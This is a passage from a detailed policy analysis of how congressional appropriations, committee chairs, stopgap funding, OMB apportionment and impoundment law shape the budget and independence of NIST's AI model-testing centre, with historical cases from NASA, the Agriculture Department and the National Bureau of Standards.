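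In Fisher's best example, NASA's appropriations act set ceilings on certain programmes. NASA could exceed these ceilings if both appropriations committees approved. In July 1984 President Reagan signed a bill with several such approval requirements and said that his administration would treat them as having no legal effect. The House committee replied that it would drop the approval requirement, but also NASA's permission to exceed the ceilings. NASA would then have needed a new law each time a programme exceeded its ceiling.

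That would have been much worse for NASA. Engineers cannot predict every problem with a spacecraft, and passing a new law can take months. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees proposing an informal agreement instead. NASA would promise not to exceed the ceilings without their approval, and the requirement would be removed from the statute. This let the committees keep their veto in practice while NASA could still exceed a ceiling without waiting for a new law.

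Both sides still have reason to make this bargain. If the executive refused to ask for consent, the committees could divide NIST's research account into dozens of fixed amounts in the text of the act. NIST would then need a new law to move even a small sum, and members of Congress would have to spend time on details they would rather leave to managers. When signing spending bills, presidents of both parties have written that they will treat approval requirements as requests for notice, but their agencies have generally kept asking for approval.

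The informal veto is a weak form of accountability, because two subcommittees can stop a decision without a vote, a published reason or a chance for the President to object. But it lets Congress respond within the year. Without it, an administration could agree to a budget in January and quietly rearrange it in February. The centre might well need that protection if NIST's managers wanted its money for something else.

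### Moving $3 million to the centre

Suppose that in April 2026 NIST's managers decide to give the centre another $3 million for computing, taken from a $40 million materials programme in the same research account. The act forbids them to take the money from the directed projects. Taking it from the manufacturing partnership, which is in another account, would be a transfer, and NIST would need specific authority from Congress.

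The increase needs notice because it is six times the $500,000 threshold and would raise the centre's budget by 30 percent. The cut needs notice too, since $3 million is 7.5 percent of the materials programme. NIST could avoid having to give notice of the cut by taking $1.5 million from each of two $40 million programmes, a cut of 3.75 percent, but the increase would still need notice. It could also try moving $500,000 at a time, but the committees would almost certainly see several such moves as one and resent the attempt to hide it.

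NIST would draft a letter explaining where the money would come from and what both programmes would do differently. The Commerce Department and the White House budget office would normally clear the letter before it went to the two committees. If it reached them on 1 May, NIST could lawfully commit the money from 31 May. Federal Budget IQ notes that agencies had to submit all reprogramming requests by July, so a manager who found the shortage in August would have to wait for the next fiscal year.

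NIST would also need the committee's consent under the explanatory statement, because $13 million is above the centre's $10 million ceiling. If the materials programme appears in the statement, NIST would also need consent to cut it. Agencies generally wait for an answer even after the 30 days have passed.

Suppose the House subcommittee objects, perhaps because a member's district has a company that depends on the materials research. The objection has no legal effect. NIST gave notice and waited, and after *Chadha* a committee cannot block the spending by itself. The ceiling is only in the statement, so under *LTV* and *Lincoln v. Vigil* it is not binding either. NIST could rent the computers on 31 May, and GAO would probably find nothing wrong. Renting them on 15 May would have violated the Antideficiency Act, even if both committees later approved.

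The subcommittee could penalise NIST's defiance in next year's bill. If it held the centre at $10 million for 2027 instead of raising the ceiling to $15 million, the centre would have gained $3 million once but lost the chance of an extra $5 million a year. Appropriators could also write the ceiling into the act, with the words "not to exceed $10,000,000", so that exceeding it next time would be illegal. Or they could cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 1 percent, or $8.4 million, but this would hurt many programmes that had nothing to do with the dispute.

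NIST's director would therefore almost certainly withdraw the request, or look for the money in a programme that nobody on the subcommittee wanted to protect. The director might also have to deal with the same people for years. Simpson, for example, who chaired the Interior subcommittee during the arsenic dispute in 2011, was chairing it again when the President signed the 2026 act, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength*.

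The committees could also approve the full $3 million, or approve $2 million and ask for a briefing on the computers' results. Either way, the exchange would probably consist of a few letters and telephone calls. If the request failed, the public record would show only that the centre had spent $10 million, as the explanatory statement allowed.

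## Committee chairs who ran agency programmes

NIST directors rarely serve more than a few years, but a subcommittee chair can control an agency's money for decades. Some chairs have used that position to stop work the executive branch wanted, or to start work it had not asked for.

### Where the power comes from

The chair controls the first draft of the bill and the report, because the subcommittee staff who write them answer to the chair. Most other members see both documents shortly before voting. A member who wants changes needs a majority for an amendment, and often has to take the money from somebody else's programme.

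In *The Power of the Purse* (1966), the political scientist Richard Fenno followed the budgets of about three dozen bureaus after the Second World War. He found that the House committee cut bureaus' requests roughly three times in four, and that the full House usually accepted the committee's figure unchanged. Fenno explained this partly by a bargain among members. Each subcommittee knew its agencies better than anyone else in the House, so the others deferred to it and expected the same in return.

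Before drafting the bill, the chair holds hearings and can question an official about one small item until the official promises to change it. Michael Kirst's *Government Without Passing Laws* (1969) examined how appropriators used hearings, committee reports and private conversations to direct agencies without changing any statute.

The chair also helps negotiate the final bill and can put back a sentence that the other chamber left out. In the explanatory statement for fiscal 2016 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2015), negotiators told every agency to follow their directions and not to "reallocate resources or reorganize activities" except as they allowed.

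Long tenure makes each of these powers stronger, because an official's successors may have to deal with the same chair.

### Jamie Whitten and Coahoma County

The Bureau of Agricultural Economics produced the Agriculture Department's statistics and much of its social research. In 1945 it had about two dozen sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists preparing to study 71 rural counties. The historian Manthorne explains in *As You Sow* that the department wanted to use the results to fit its programmes to local ways of life. In Bell County, Texas, the anthropologist Oscar Lewis spent eleven weeks recording soils, schools and landholding, and comparing the habits of Czech and German farmers with those of their neighbours.

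Frank Alexander completed the first of these surveys, on Coahoma County in the Mississippi Delta. In a draft for the department's own use, he described complete segregation of Black and white residents. White plantation owners enforced the law, and Black residents could not vote, hold office or take part in county organisations. According to the Rural Sociological Society's *Congress Strikes Again* (2012), the department had described racial inequality before, and Alexander's draft differed little from its other surveys in the South.

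Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi Democrat, sat on the House subcommittee that funded the department but did not yet chair it. At its 1946 hearings he called the draft "slanderous" and a "gross misrepresentation", and complained of "vicious attacks on a county and its people". Alexander was substantially right, at least about voting, because Mississippi used a poll tax, a literacy test and intimidation to keep nearly all its Black citizens from the polls.

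That June, the U.S. Congress' *Department of Agriculture Appropriation Act, 1947* (1946) gave the bureau $2,163,457 for "economic investigations", about half of its direct appropriation. None of that money could go to "conducting cultural surveys", state and county land-use planning, or regional offices. The Rural Sociological Society reports that the bureau also lost staff and money. The act does not include the previous year's figure, so it does not show the size of the cut.

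The bans on planning and regional offices support the historian Richard Kirkendall's view that the Coahoma draft was only part of a larger fight over what the department should do. The bureau had made other enemies during the war, when its economists proposed moving much of the South out of cotton. Whitten gave the bureau's opponents a vivid example, but he probably would not have won the ban without their help.

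Congress was already willing to forbid unwelcome findings about farming. The same act barred the department from paying any employee who made "any prediction, oral or written" about future cotton prices. Congress first imposed that ban in the late 1920s, after a government forecast of falling prices angered cotton growers. In 1929 it also put a ban on publishing such predictions into permanent law, where it stayed until 2008.

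The rider on cultural surveys limited only what the government could pay for, so Lewis was able to publish his Bell County survey through Washington University in 1948. Walter Goldschmidt, who worked for the same division of the bureau, also had to publish elsewhere, although in his case the executive suppressed the work. He had compared two farming towns in California and concluded that one was poorer because the farms around it were larger. Landowners feared that his findings would help the government limit how much land could receive subsidised water. Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson refused to let the department publish the study and abolished Goldschmidt's job.

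Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson abolished the bureau itself in 1953, when Republicans controlled the House and Whitten was in the minority. Most of the division's work continued in a smaller branch elsewhere in the department.

Whitten attacked that work again in 1955, this time as chairman. In a conference report, he and the other negotiators insisted that the department discontinue research projects "of limited value", including rural sociology, "population dynamics" and research on the orchids of Guatemala. Because the demand appeared only in the report, it lacked the legal force of the 1946 ban. Sociologists began planning a campaign to defend the research, and the department continued to employ people to study the farm population.

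### The permanent secretary of agriculture

Whitten became chairman of the agriculture subcommittee in 1949 and held the post for about four decades, apart from two years of Republican control. Eleven agriculture secretaries served during that period, and people in Washington called him the "permanent secretary of agriculture". He also chaired the full Appropriations Committee from 1979 through 1992, according to the University of Mississippi Libraries' *Jamie L. Whitten Collection*.

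Whitten used his position as subcommittee chair to protect farm programmes that presidents wanted to cut, and to resist programmes he disliked. When doctors and campaigners reported severe hunger in the rural South in the late 1960s, he doubted them. Nick Kotz's *Let Them Eat Promises* (1969) describes how committee investigators questioned poor people who had talked about going without food. Whitten also published *That We May Live* (1966), a defence of pesticides in response to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. In 1971 his subcommittee took charge of the budget of the new Environmental Protection Agency, which regulated pesticides.

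John Rooney, a Brooklyn Democrat, had similar power over the State Department. He chaired a predecessor of today's House CJS subcommittee for most of the years from 1949 to 1974. Rooney knew the department's accounts in detail and repeatedly cut its requests, especially for cultural exchanges and for entertaining foreign guests, which he mocked as money for drink. Some embassies relied on ambassadors who could pay for receptions themselves. Rooney was much kinder to the FBI, whose budget he also oversaw, and was proud of never having cut a request from its director, J. Edgar Hoover. Both agencies went through the same budget procedure, so the difference in treatment reflects Rooney's preferences more than his ability to spot waste.

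Rooney narrowly survived a primary challenge in 1972 and retired two years later. In 1975 House Democrats began voting on the chair of each appropriations subcommittee, instead of leaving the choice largely to seniority. Even a chair with a safe seat now needed the support of colleagues from other parts of the country. Whitten kept the agriculture subcommittee, but it lost jurisdiction over the environmental and consumer agencies.

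Whitten's support could also keep a project going against the executive's wishes. NASA was building a factory in his district to make a new rocket motor for the shuttle, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush proposed cancelling the motor. Congress funded it for another year. Whitten, who was in poor health, then lost the chair of the full committee, and in 1993 Congress cancelled the motor after spending about $2 billion on it. The project had lost its most powerful supporter, though rising costs and pressure to reduce the deficit might have ended it anyway.

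### A spacecraft for Europa

John Culberson, a Texas Republican, wanted to expand an agency's work. He believed that life existed in the ocean under the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, and wanted NASA to look for it. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had ranked a Europa orbiter second among the large planetary missions for the decade beginning in 2013, but NASA's leaders were reluctant to start one while their science budget was tight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Gets Big Boost in Final FY2016 Appropriations Bill* gives the sums, in millions of dollars:

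| Fiscal year | NASA's request for Europa | Provided by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 | 75 |
| 2014 | 0 | 80 |
| 2015 | 15 | 100 |
| 2016 | 30 | 175 |

Congress provided $430 million over the four years, almost ten times what NASA had requested. Culberson did not become chairman of the House CJS subcommittee until Frank Wolf retired in January 2015, so he won the first three increases as an ordinary member whose chairman agreed with him. "NASA headquarters was prepared to let the Europa mission die," he said (AmericaSpace, *New 2016 NASA Budget Fully Funds Europa Mission, Including Lander*, 2015).

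As chairman, he also decided much of the mission's design. The Space Review explained that NASA was planning a spacecraft, now called Europa Clipper, to orbit Jupiter and fly past Europa dozens of times. The House's first draft for fiscal 2016 included $140 million for the mission, according to The Planetary Society's *\[Updated\] House NASA Funding Bill Proposes a Fantastic Budget for Planetary Science*. The final act provided $175 million for "an orbiter with a lander". It also required NASA to use the Space Launch System, its own large rocket, and to "plan for a launch no later than 2022".

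AIP's *FY17 Appropriations Bills* describes how Culberson held a hearing on ocean worlds in March 2016 and the House committee's report then asked for the Europa orbiter and lander to be launched separately. The resulting fiscal 2017 law required NASA to plan to launch the orbiter by 2022 and the lander by 2024, according to the text quoted in NASA Watch's *Congress Just Ordered NASA to Go to Europa Twice*.

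Some of these orders were firmer than others. The order that NASA "shall use the Space Launch System" left it no choice of rocket. The order to "plan for" a launch required a schedule, which NASA could provide without having a spacecraft ready by the launch date. NASA was especially unenthusiastic about the lander, because nobody had yet seen Europa's surface in enough detail to choose a safe landing site.

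Culberson lost his seat in November 2018, after opponents used his interest in Europa against him. The fiscal 2019 appropriations act, which Congress passed the following February, still provided $545 million for Clipper and $195 million for the lander. After that, support for the lander faded, and NASA never approved it as a mission.

Clipper survived, but it did not fly on the Space Launch System, the rocket Culberson had required. The White House budget office estimated in 2019 that a commercial rocket would save more than $1.5 billion, and engineers later worried that the Space Launch System's vibration could damage the spacecraft. In December 2020 Congress allowed NASA to choose another rocket. Clipper launched on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy in October 2024 and should reach Jupiter in 2030.

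Culberson deserves much of the credit for Clipper, because without the early money NASA would probably have started it years later, if at all. His technical decisions were much less successful. The requirement to use NASA's rocket delayed the choice of a cheaper one, and the lander took money and staff time but never flew.

### Why one member could prevail

These members mostly fought over items that mattered more to them than to anyone who could have stopped them. Congress added $145 million to NASA's Europa request for 2016, which was less than 1 percent of the agency's $19.3 billion budget. No president was likely to veto a whole spending bill over that amount, or over a sentence about cultural surveys.

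They also had allies. Whitten's complaint matched what cotton growers and the large farm organisations already wanted. Planetary scientists supported Culberson, and the rocket requirement probably helped him with Richard Shelby, the Alabama Republican who chaired the Senate's CJS subcommittee, because NASA manages the Space Launch System from Alabama.

A ban imposed by a chair will probably outlast the chair more easily than a project will. Wolf's restrictions on dealing with China have lasted partly because they cost nothing to renew. The Europa lander needed hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding and someone willing to argue for it every year. Clipper was in a stronger position than the lander in 2018 because NASA had adopted it, engineers were already designing and building it, and scientists wanted the results.

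The American centre is so small that one committee chair could transform it. Raising its budget from $10 million to the $27 million in the President's request would cost $17 million, or 0.02 percent of the $81.06 billion in the Senate committee's CJS bill for 2027. A hostile chair could do comparable damage by removing the sentence about the centre from the explanatory statement and telling NIST's director not to replace the money.

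However, growth that depended on one patron would be fragile. Culberson's funding left NASA's contractors with a partly built spacecraft, but the centre would spend most of a similar increase on people and rented computers. The specialists could be gone within a year if the patron lost an election.

A friendly chair might also want to choose the tests. A member worried about biological weapons could reasonably ask the centre to examine that danger in every new frontier model. Writing a particular test into law would be riskier, because developers might soon train models to pass it, and the centre would have to keep paying for it until Congress changed the law.

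### The CJS chairs in 2026 and 2027

Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the House CJS subcommittee. His 2027 bill and its report are the best evidence of his position on AI testing, since he is not known for any particular view on it. They would raise the centre's funding ceiling but cut funding for NIST's laboratories. When the subcommittee approved the bill in April, Rogers spoke about the Moon, Mars and competition with China, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Clears NASA Bill on Party-Line Vote*.

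Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chairs the Senate's CJS subcommittee and has shown more interest in NIST's AI work. In 2023 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make federal agencies follow NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. It would also have required NIST to develop ways to test AI systems the government buys. Moran and Rogers both helped negotiate the 2026 act, but Moran's interest in AI standards has not yet produced a large budget for the centre.

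Both men will lose their chairs in January 2027. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The law firm Steptoe, in its appropriations newsletter *The Topline* (2026), expects Rosa DeLauro to chair the full House committee and Patty Murray the Senate committee. Susan Collins, the Senate committee's current chair, lost her seat, and Moran is considering a bid to succeed her as its top Republican. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who has more seniority, also plans to seek that post.

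Grace Meng of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the senior Democrats on the two CJS subcommittees, are in line to chair them, although their party has not settled the assignments. Meng objected in April to the proposed cuts at NIST, but she was defending research funding in general, so her objection is weak evidence of how much she would give the centre. Van Hollen has a local reason to protect NIST, because its main campus is in Gaithersburg, Maryland. He has also supported a joint House–Senate committee on AI. On 1 December he lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, which leaves him free to concentrate on committee work.

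Meng and Van Hollen may decide the centre's money for 2027 as well as for 2028. Steptoe thinks Congress will most likely extend the current stopgap into the new year, and points out that Democrats have a strong incentive to finish the 2027 bills once they control the committees. They would still need Republican help, because most spending bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, four more than the Democrats have, and President Trump could veto the result. Moran could therefore keep considerable influence over the centre without a chairmanship.

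None of these members is likely to match Whitten's four decades soon. House Republicans have limited their chairs to six years since 1995, though they sometimes grant exceptions. House Democrats have no such limit, so a Democrat who kept winning elections and kept colleagues' support could chair the CJS subcommittee for a long time. NIST's managers have good reason to learn early what a new chair cares about.

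### A letter from members without the purse

Members outside the appropriations committees can also influence the centre, mainly through publicity and the threat of legislation. In December 2023, when the US AI Safety Institute was a few weeks old, Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, and other committee leaders wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They had learned that NIST planned to fund AI safety research at outside organisations, and Politico reported that the think tank RAND was expected to receive some of the money.

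The letter's signatories objected that NIST had not announced a competition or explained how it would choose the recipients. They also argued that AI safety researchers often cited one another and did not expose their work to enough outside criticism. They asked NIST for a briefing and urged it to hold the awards to ordinary scientific standards. NIST replied publicly that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision.

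No large award to RAND is known to have followed. The letter probably made it harder to defend an award made without competition, but it may not have been decisive, because the institute had hardly any money to give out. Congress did not provide the $10 million for fiscal 2024 until the following March. The signatories could not have withheld that money themselves, but appropriators were still writing the bill when the letter became public, and a bipartisan complaint from the committee that oversees NIST was hard to ignore.

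The request for open competition was reasonable and did not specify what any study should find. The criticism of the whole field was more delicate, because officials who wanted to avoid another letter could have responded either by improving their peer review or by staying away from researchers whose conclusions the committee seemed to distrust.

Lofgren is now poised to chair the Science Committee. She wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", so that the administration cannot withhold research funds or move them to its own projects, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Her committee could use the bill that would establish the centre to require open competition for its research awards. NIST would then have to follow that rule every year, whoever chaired the CJS subcommittees.

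## Money that is late, withheld or redirected

Congress has not yet approved the centre's funding for fiscal 2027, so the centre is running on a continuing resolution that President Trump signed on 2 September and that expires on 11 December. As of 30 November, the House had passed three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*.

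Section 101 of the stopgap, as printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, funds projects and activities that agencies carried out in 2026, "at a rate for operations" taken from the 2026 acts and under the same conditions. Another standard section bars new activities, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*. The centre can test a new model because it tested models last year, but it would probably have to wait to start the grants on AI chip security in the House bill.

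Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies, for programmes that can't manage on last year's terms. The White House budget office (OMB) collects agencies' requests and sends Congress a list. In late November it sent one for a stopgap lasting until 31 March, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The requests include $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines. None of Akin's examples concerns NIST or the centre, but Akin did not print the whole list. The administration has asked Congress to nearly triple the centre's budget. If the full list also omits the centre, the administration is willing to wait until spring for that increase.

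Some Democrats would prefer a stopgap funding bill that ends in February, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). By the first week of December, negotiators were working towards late March, Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran military* reported. The main dispute was over limits on the war in Iran. Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, predicted on 5 December that the stopgap would extend into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*.

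If the talks fail, funding will lapse on 12 December, for the third time in 2026. Most of the centre's work would probably stop, although NIST might have some money left from earlier years. A long lapse could especially harm voluntary testing. The lapse in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the 30 days of early access that developers may give the government. During a lapse that long, a developer could share a model with the government and release it to the public before the testers returned.

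### Six months at last year's rate

A stopgap that funds the centre at $10 million a year from 1 October to 31 March (182 days) would give it about $5 million (10 × 182 ÷ 365). At the $27 million a year in the President's request, the centre would receive about $13.5 million over the same period, or $8.5 million more.

Suppose Congress then approved the full $27 million. The centre would have $22 million for the remaining 183 days, a rate of about $44 million a year. It could hardly hire fast enough to spend that much. NIST could carry the unspent money into fiscal 2028, because its research account does not expire, so the centre would mainly lose time. If recruiting a specialist and getting a security clearance took six months, specialists who might have started by April 2027 would start in October instead.

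Funding at "last year's rate" may also leave the centre with less than it had in 2026. It had about $15 million that year, including half of its $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the September stopgap extended the fund itself, but that does not give the centre a second loan. Without one, its half-year budget falls from about $7.5 million to $5 million.

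NIST could make up the difference, because the stopgap sets a rate for the research account and the $10 million ceiling for the centre is not in the law. NIST's laboratories would have about $421 million for the 182 days, and giving the centre another $8.5 million would take 2 percent of that. But the 2026 conditions still apply, so NIST would have to notify the committees under section 505 and would normally wait for their consent. Continuing resolutions also usually require agencies to take only the most limited funding action that keeps existing work going, which makes doubling a programme hard to defend.

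NIST's managers have a further reason for caution, because the House bill would cut the laboratories' budget to $725.4 million for the year. If NIST spent at last year's rate until 31 March and the House figure then became law, the laboratories would have about $305 million for the second half of the year, 28 percent less than for the first. A manager who feared that outcome would start saving in October and would hesitate to promise the centre money that the laboratories might need back.

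### Fifteen days at a time

Money can arrive slowly even after Congress has voted it, because an agency can't spend it until OMB apportions it. NIST's research account went through the following stages in fiscal 2026:

| Date | Money available to the research account |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | No new money, because funding had lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap, lasting until 30 January |
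| 23 January 2026 | A full-year act, with about a month's share released automatically |
| 21 February 2026 | Another 15 days' share |
| 6 March 2026 | Another 15 days' share |
| 20 March 2026 | A share lasting until 10 April |
| 10 April 2026 | The full year's $1,249.2 million |

*Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the stopgap dates. In a letter of 21 February, OMB (2026) released the first 15 days' share to 16 Commerce Department accounts. Its March letters covered only three accounts: NIST's research and construction accounts and NOAA's main account. OMB approved the full-year apportionment on 10 April, the 192nd day of NIST's fiscal year.

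The law gives OMB 30 days after enactment to apportion the money, but OMB took 77 days for NIST. Late apportionment was common in 2026. The *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes the administration's budget practices, counts 164 appropriations that OMB apportioned at least 30 days after the deadline.

Fifteen days' share of a $10 million annual budget is about $411,000, less than the computing for one thorough evaluation, which is roughly estimated to cost $500,000. The centre was not limited to that sum, because NIST could move money within the account. But a manager who is sure of money for only the next two weeks will hesitate to sign a year-long contract for computer chips or offer someone a job.

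NIST's spending plan, due on 9 March, was late too. On 27 March NIST was still "awaiting Executive Branch approval", according to its *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026). Slides that NIST presented on 16 June still show the plan "under Executive Branch review", which would make it more than three months late, but that label may be out of date. It appears on a calendar of the budget year that NIST had already used in March. No public record gives the day the review ended.

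The end of the review mattered less after 10 April, because OMB did not make NIST's money depend on the plan. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a web page that reproduces the apportionment, shows only one footnote, which concerns old bills from cancelled appropriations. Protect Democracy counts 182 apportionments in fiscal 2026 that required an agency to follow a separate spending plan, but lists none for Commerce, NIST's department. Under such a requirement, an agency with $510 million in an account and an approved plan covering $232 million can spend only $232 million.

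OMB could use the same method on the centre. The Antideficiency Act makes an amount in an apportionment binding on the agency, but the $10 million in the explanatory statement is not binding. The 2026 apportionment has separate lines for NIST's directed projects and for $5.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, about half the size of the centre's loan, but none for the centre's regular money. If OMB added one, the White House would have firmer control over the centre's budget than Congress has now.

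### The 1974 Act and the pocket rescission

Presidents have sometimes refused to spend money that Congress had approved. Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programmes he disliked, including grants for sewage treatment. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which allows two kinds of withholding.

A deferral is a temporary delay in spending. The President may defer money to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where a law specifically allows it, and must tell Congress. Disagreement with a programme is not a lawful reason, and a deferral can't last beyond the end of the fiscal year. Ordinary delays in running a programme do not count as deferrals. NIST's apportionment was late in 2026, but OMB kept releasing a proportional share, so the delay would be hard to call an impoundment.

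A rescission cancels money permanently, and only Congress can approve one. The President sends a proposal and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does not agree in that time, the President must release it. The Impoundment Control Act limits Senate debate on these proposals, so a simple majority can pass one. This lets the majority party undo a spending deal that needed 60 votes without the other party's support. In July 2025 Congress approved a rescission package for the first time since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The President had asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion.

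In late August 2025 the administration went further and proposed to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which was due to expire on 30 September. The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a proposal, so the expiring money would lapse before the 45 days ended, without a vote in Congress. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission. GAO has concluded that the Act does not permit it.

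Aid groups sued, and a federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order. The majority thought the 1974 Act probably prevents private groups from bringing such a suit, but stressed that this view was preliminary. The Court has not ruled on whether pocket rescissions are legal. The Act lets the head of GAO sue, but GAO has done so only once, in 1975, and the case ended without a judgment after the government released the money.

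On 25 September 2026, the administration again proposed rescinding money, this time $810 million across 11 proposals, some of which covered Commerce Department funds, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called any rescission without Congress's approval "a clear violation of the law". Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed banning rescission requests in the last 90 days before money expires.

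The centre is fairly safe from this manoeuvre because money in NIST's research account has no expiry date. If the President proposed to cancel some of it in late September and Congress did nothing, NIST would get it back in the new fiscal year. Congress could still vote to cancel the money through an ordinary rescission.

But the centre could lose its money without an impoundment, because the Act protects only the lump sum that Congress appropriated for NIST's research. If NIST spent $8 million of the centre's $10 million on materials science, the committees could object under section 505, but GAO would have no impoundment to report.

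### A changed centre on the same budget

In 2026 the executive changed the centre's leadership, stopped its publications and began to change who its officials reported to, while its annual funding stayed at $10 million.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, to run the centre. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the White House had him removed after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

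CNA reported that in about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In May the department removed a section of its website on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer's sources said that testing continued as before.

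Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 12 October a White House official confirmed a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November officials had been asked to report there informally.

The administration's stated reason for the move was coordination. The White House official said that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This argument has some merit. Transformer describes how the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 after a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it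 went offline, but the results had little effect on the decision. A director who worked near those advisers might have had more influence. Some supporters of the move also hope it will bring the centre more money.

National security is the other argument for tighter control. A detailed account of how testers broke a model's safeguards could help someone else break them, and the White House already works with the intelligence agencies that would have to judge the risk. That is a good reason to withhold some details but a weak reason to withhold every report, since the centre had published evaluations of Chinese models without giving instructions for misusing them. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied that the President had set up the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

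Critics fear that the White House will change or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work. No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House altered. But outsiders could find one only by comparing the centre's results with what it released, and it has released no assessments since June. The releases stopped four months before the reported plan to move officials, while the centre was still inside the Commerce Department, so keeping it there would not by itself restore publication.

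If NIST pays three officials $250,000 each, including benefits, while they work for the White House, $750,000 that Congress gave to NIST is paying for another office's work. GAO has held since 1985 that an agency generally may not lend staff to another without repayment, because Congress decides how much each office gets. It allows an exception where the work also serves the lending agency's own purposes. The exception would probably cover officials who kept running the centre from the White House, but not those who became general advisers on AI.

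### The battery additive of 1953

The Commerce Department once removed a head of NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, because of a test result. Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau had tested battery additives for decades without finding one that worked, and it found that AD-X2 didn't work either.

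Ritchie collected testimonials from satisfied customers and complained to members of Congress. The Senate's small business committee took up his case and arranged a separate test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose results his supporters read as favourable. In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the bureau's work to bar him from selling the powder by mail.

Sinclair Weeks, a manufacturer who had just become President Eisenhower's Commerce Secretary, sided with Ritchie. The Post Office suspended its order, and in March Weeks forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that he was not a scientist, but that the bureau had given too little attention to what happened in the market. He meant that customers were buying AD-X2 and liked it.

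Scientists protested across the country, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the bureau's staff might leave. In April Weeks agreed to keep Astin on while the National Academy of Sciences examined the tests. He made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn the Academy's committee reported that the bureau had done its work well and that AD-X2 had no value.

Astin won mainly because other people could check his results. The bureau had published its findings on additives, a laboratory could repeat the experiment with a few batteries, and an independent body agreed to judge it. Outside scientists cannot defend the centre's results this way while those results are secret. The centre also has far fewer staff than the bureau had, so a threat by them to resign would have less effect, and many of them could easily get better-paid jobs anyway.

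Weeks objected to a finding, whereas Burns had been in the job for four days and had not had time to produce one. Burns's removal is therefore evidence about whom the White House trusts, but it is little evidence of how the White House would treat an unwelcome test. The halt in publication is closer to what happened in 1953, though the comparison is imperfect because Weeks attacked one result in public and had to give his reasons.

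Senators had pressed the bureau on Ritchie's behalf before Weeks did, so the affair does not show Congress protecting the bureau. Weeks retreated because of scientists and the press, without any appropriator having to threaten his budget.

### What appropriators could do

Appropriators could respond to the changes at the centre by using report language to direct NIST to resume publishing by a set deadline. They could also add a rider to the act that bars spending money to delay a report for more than, say, 60 days. Or they could withhold part of the Commerce Secretary's office budget until the reports are published. This would affect the people who can end the delay, whereas withholding money from NIST would hurt the testers.

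A rider on who supervises the centre's officials would be harder to enforce, because the administration could argue that the President is entitled to direct the executive branch. The Justice Department argued similarly in 2011 that the ban on dealings with China could not restrict the President's diplomacy. That objection would be weaker against a requirement to publish, especially one with an exception for classified details.

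So far appropriators do not seem to have tried any of these on the centre's behalf. The House committee approved its bill in May, before publication stopped. The Senate committee released its bill in November, after all the main changes, so the entry for NIST in its explanatory statement is the first place to look for a response. Otherwise Congress has relied on letters and questions, including Senator Budd's request in June, but the reports have not resumed.

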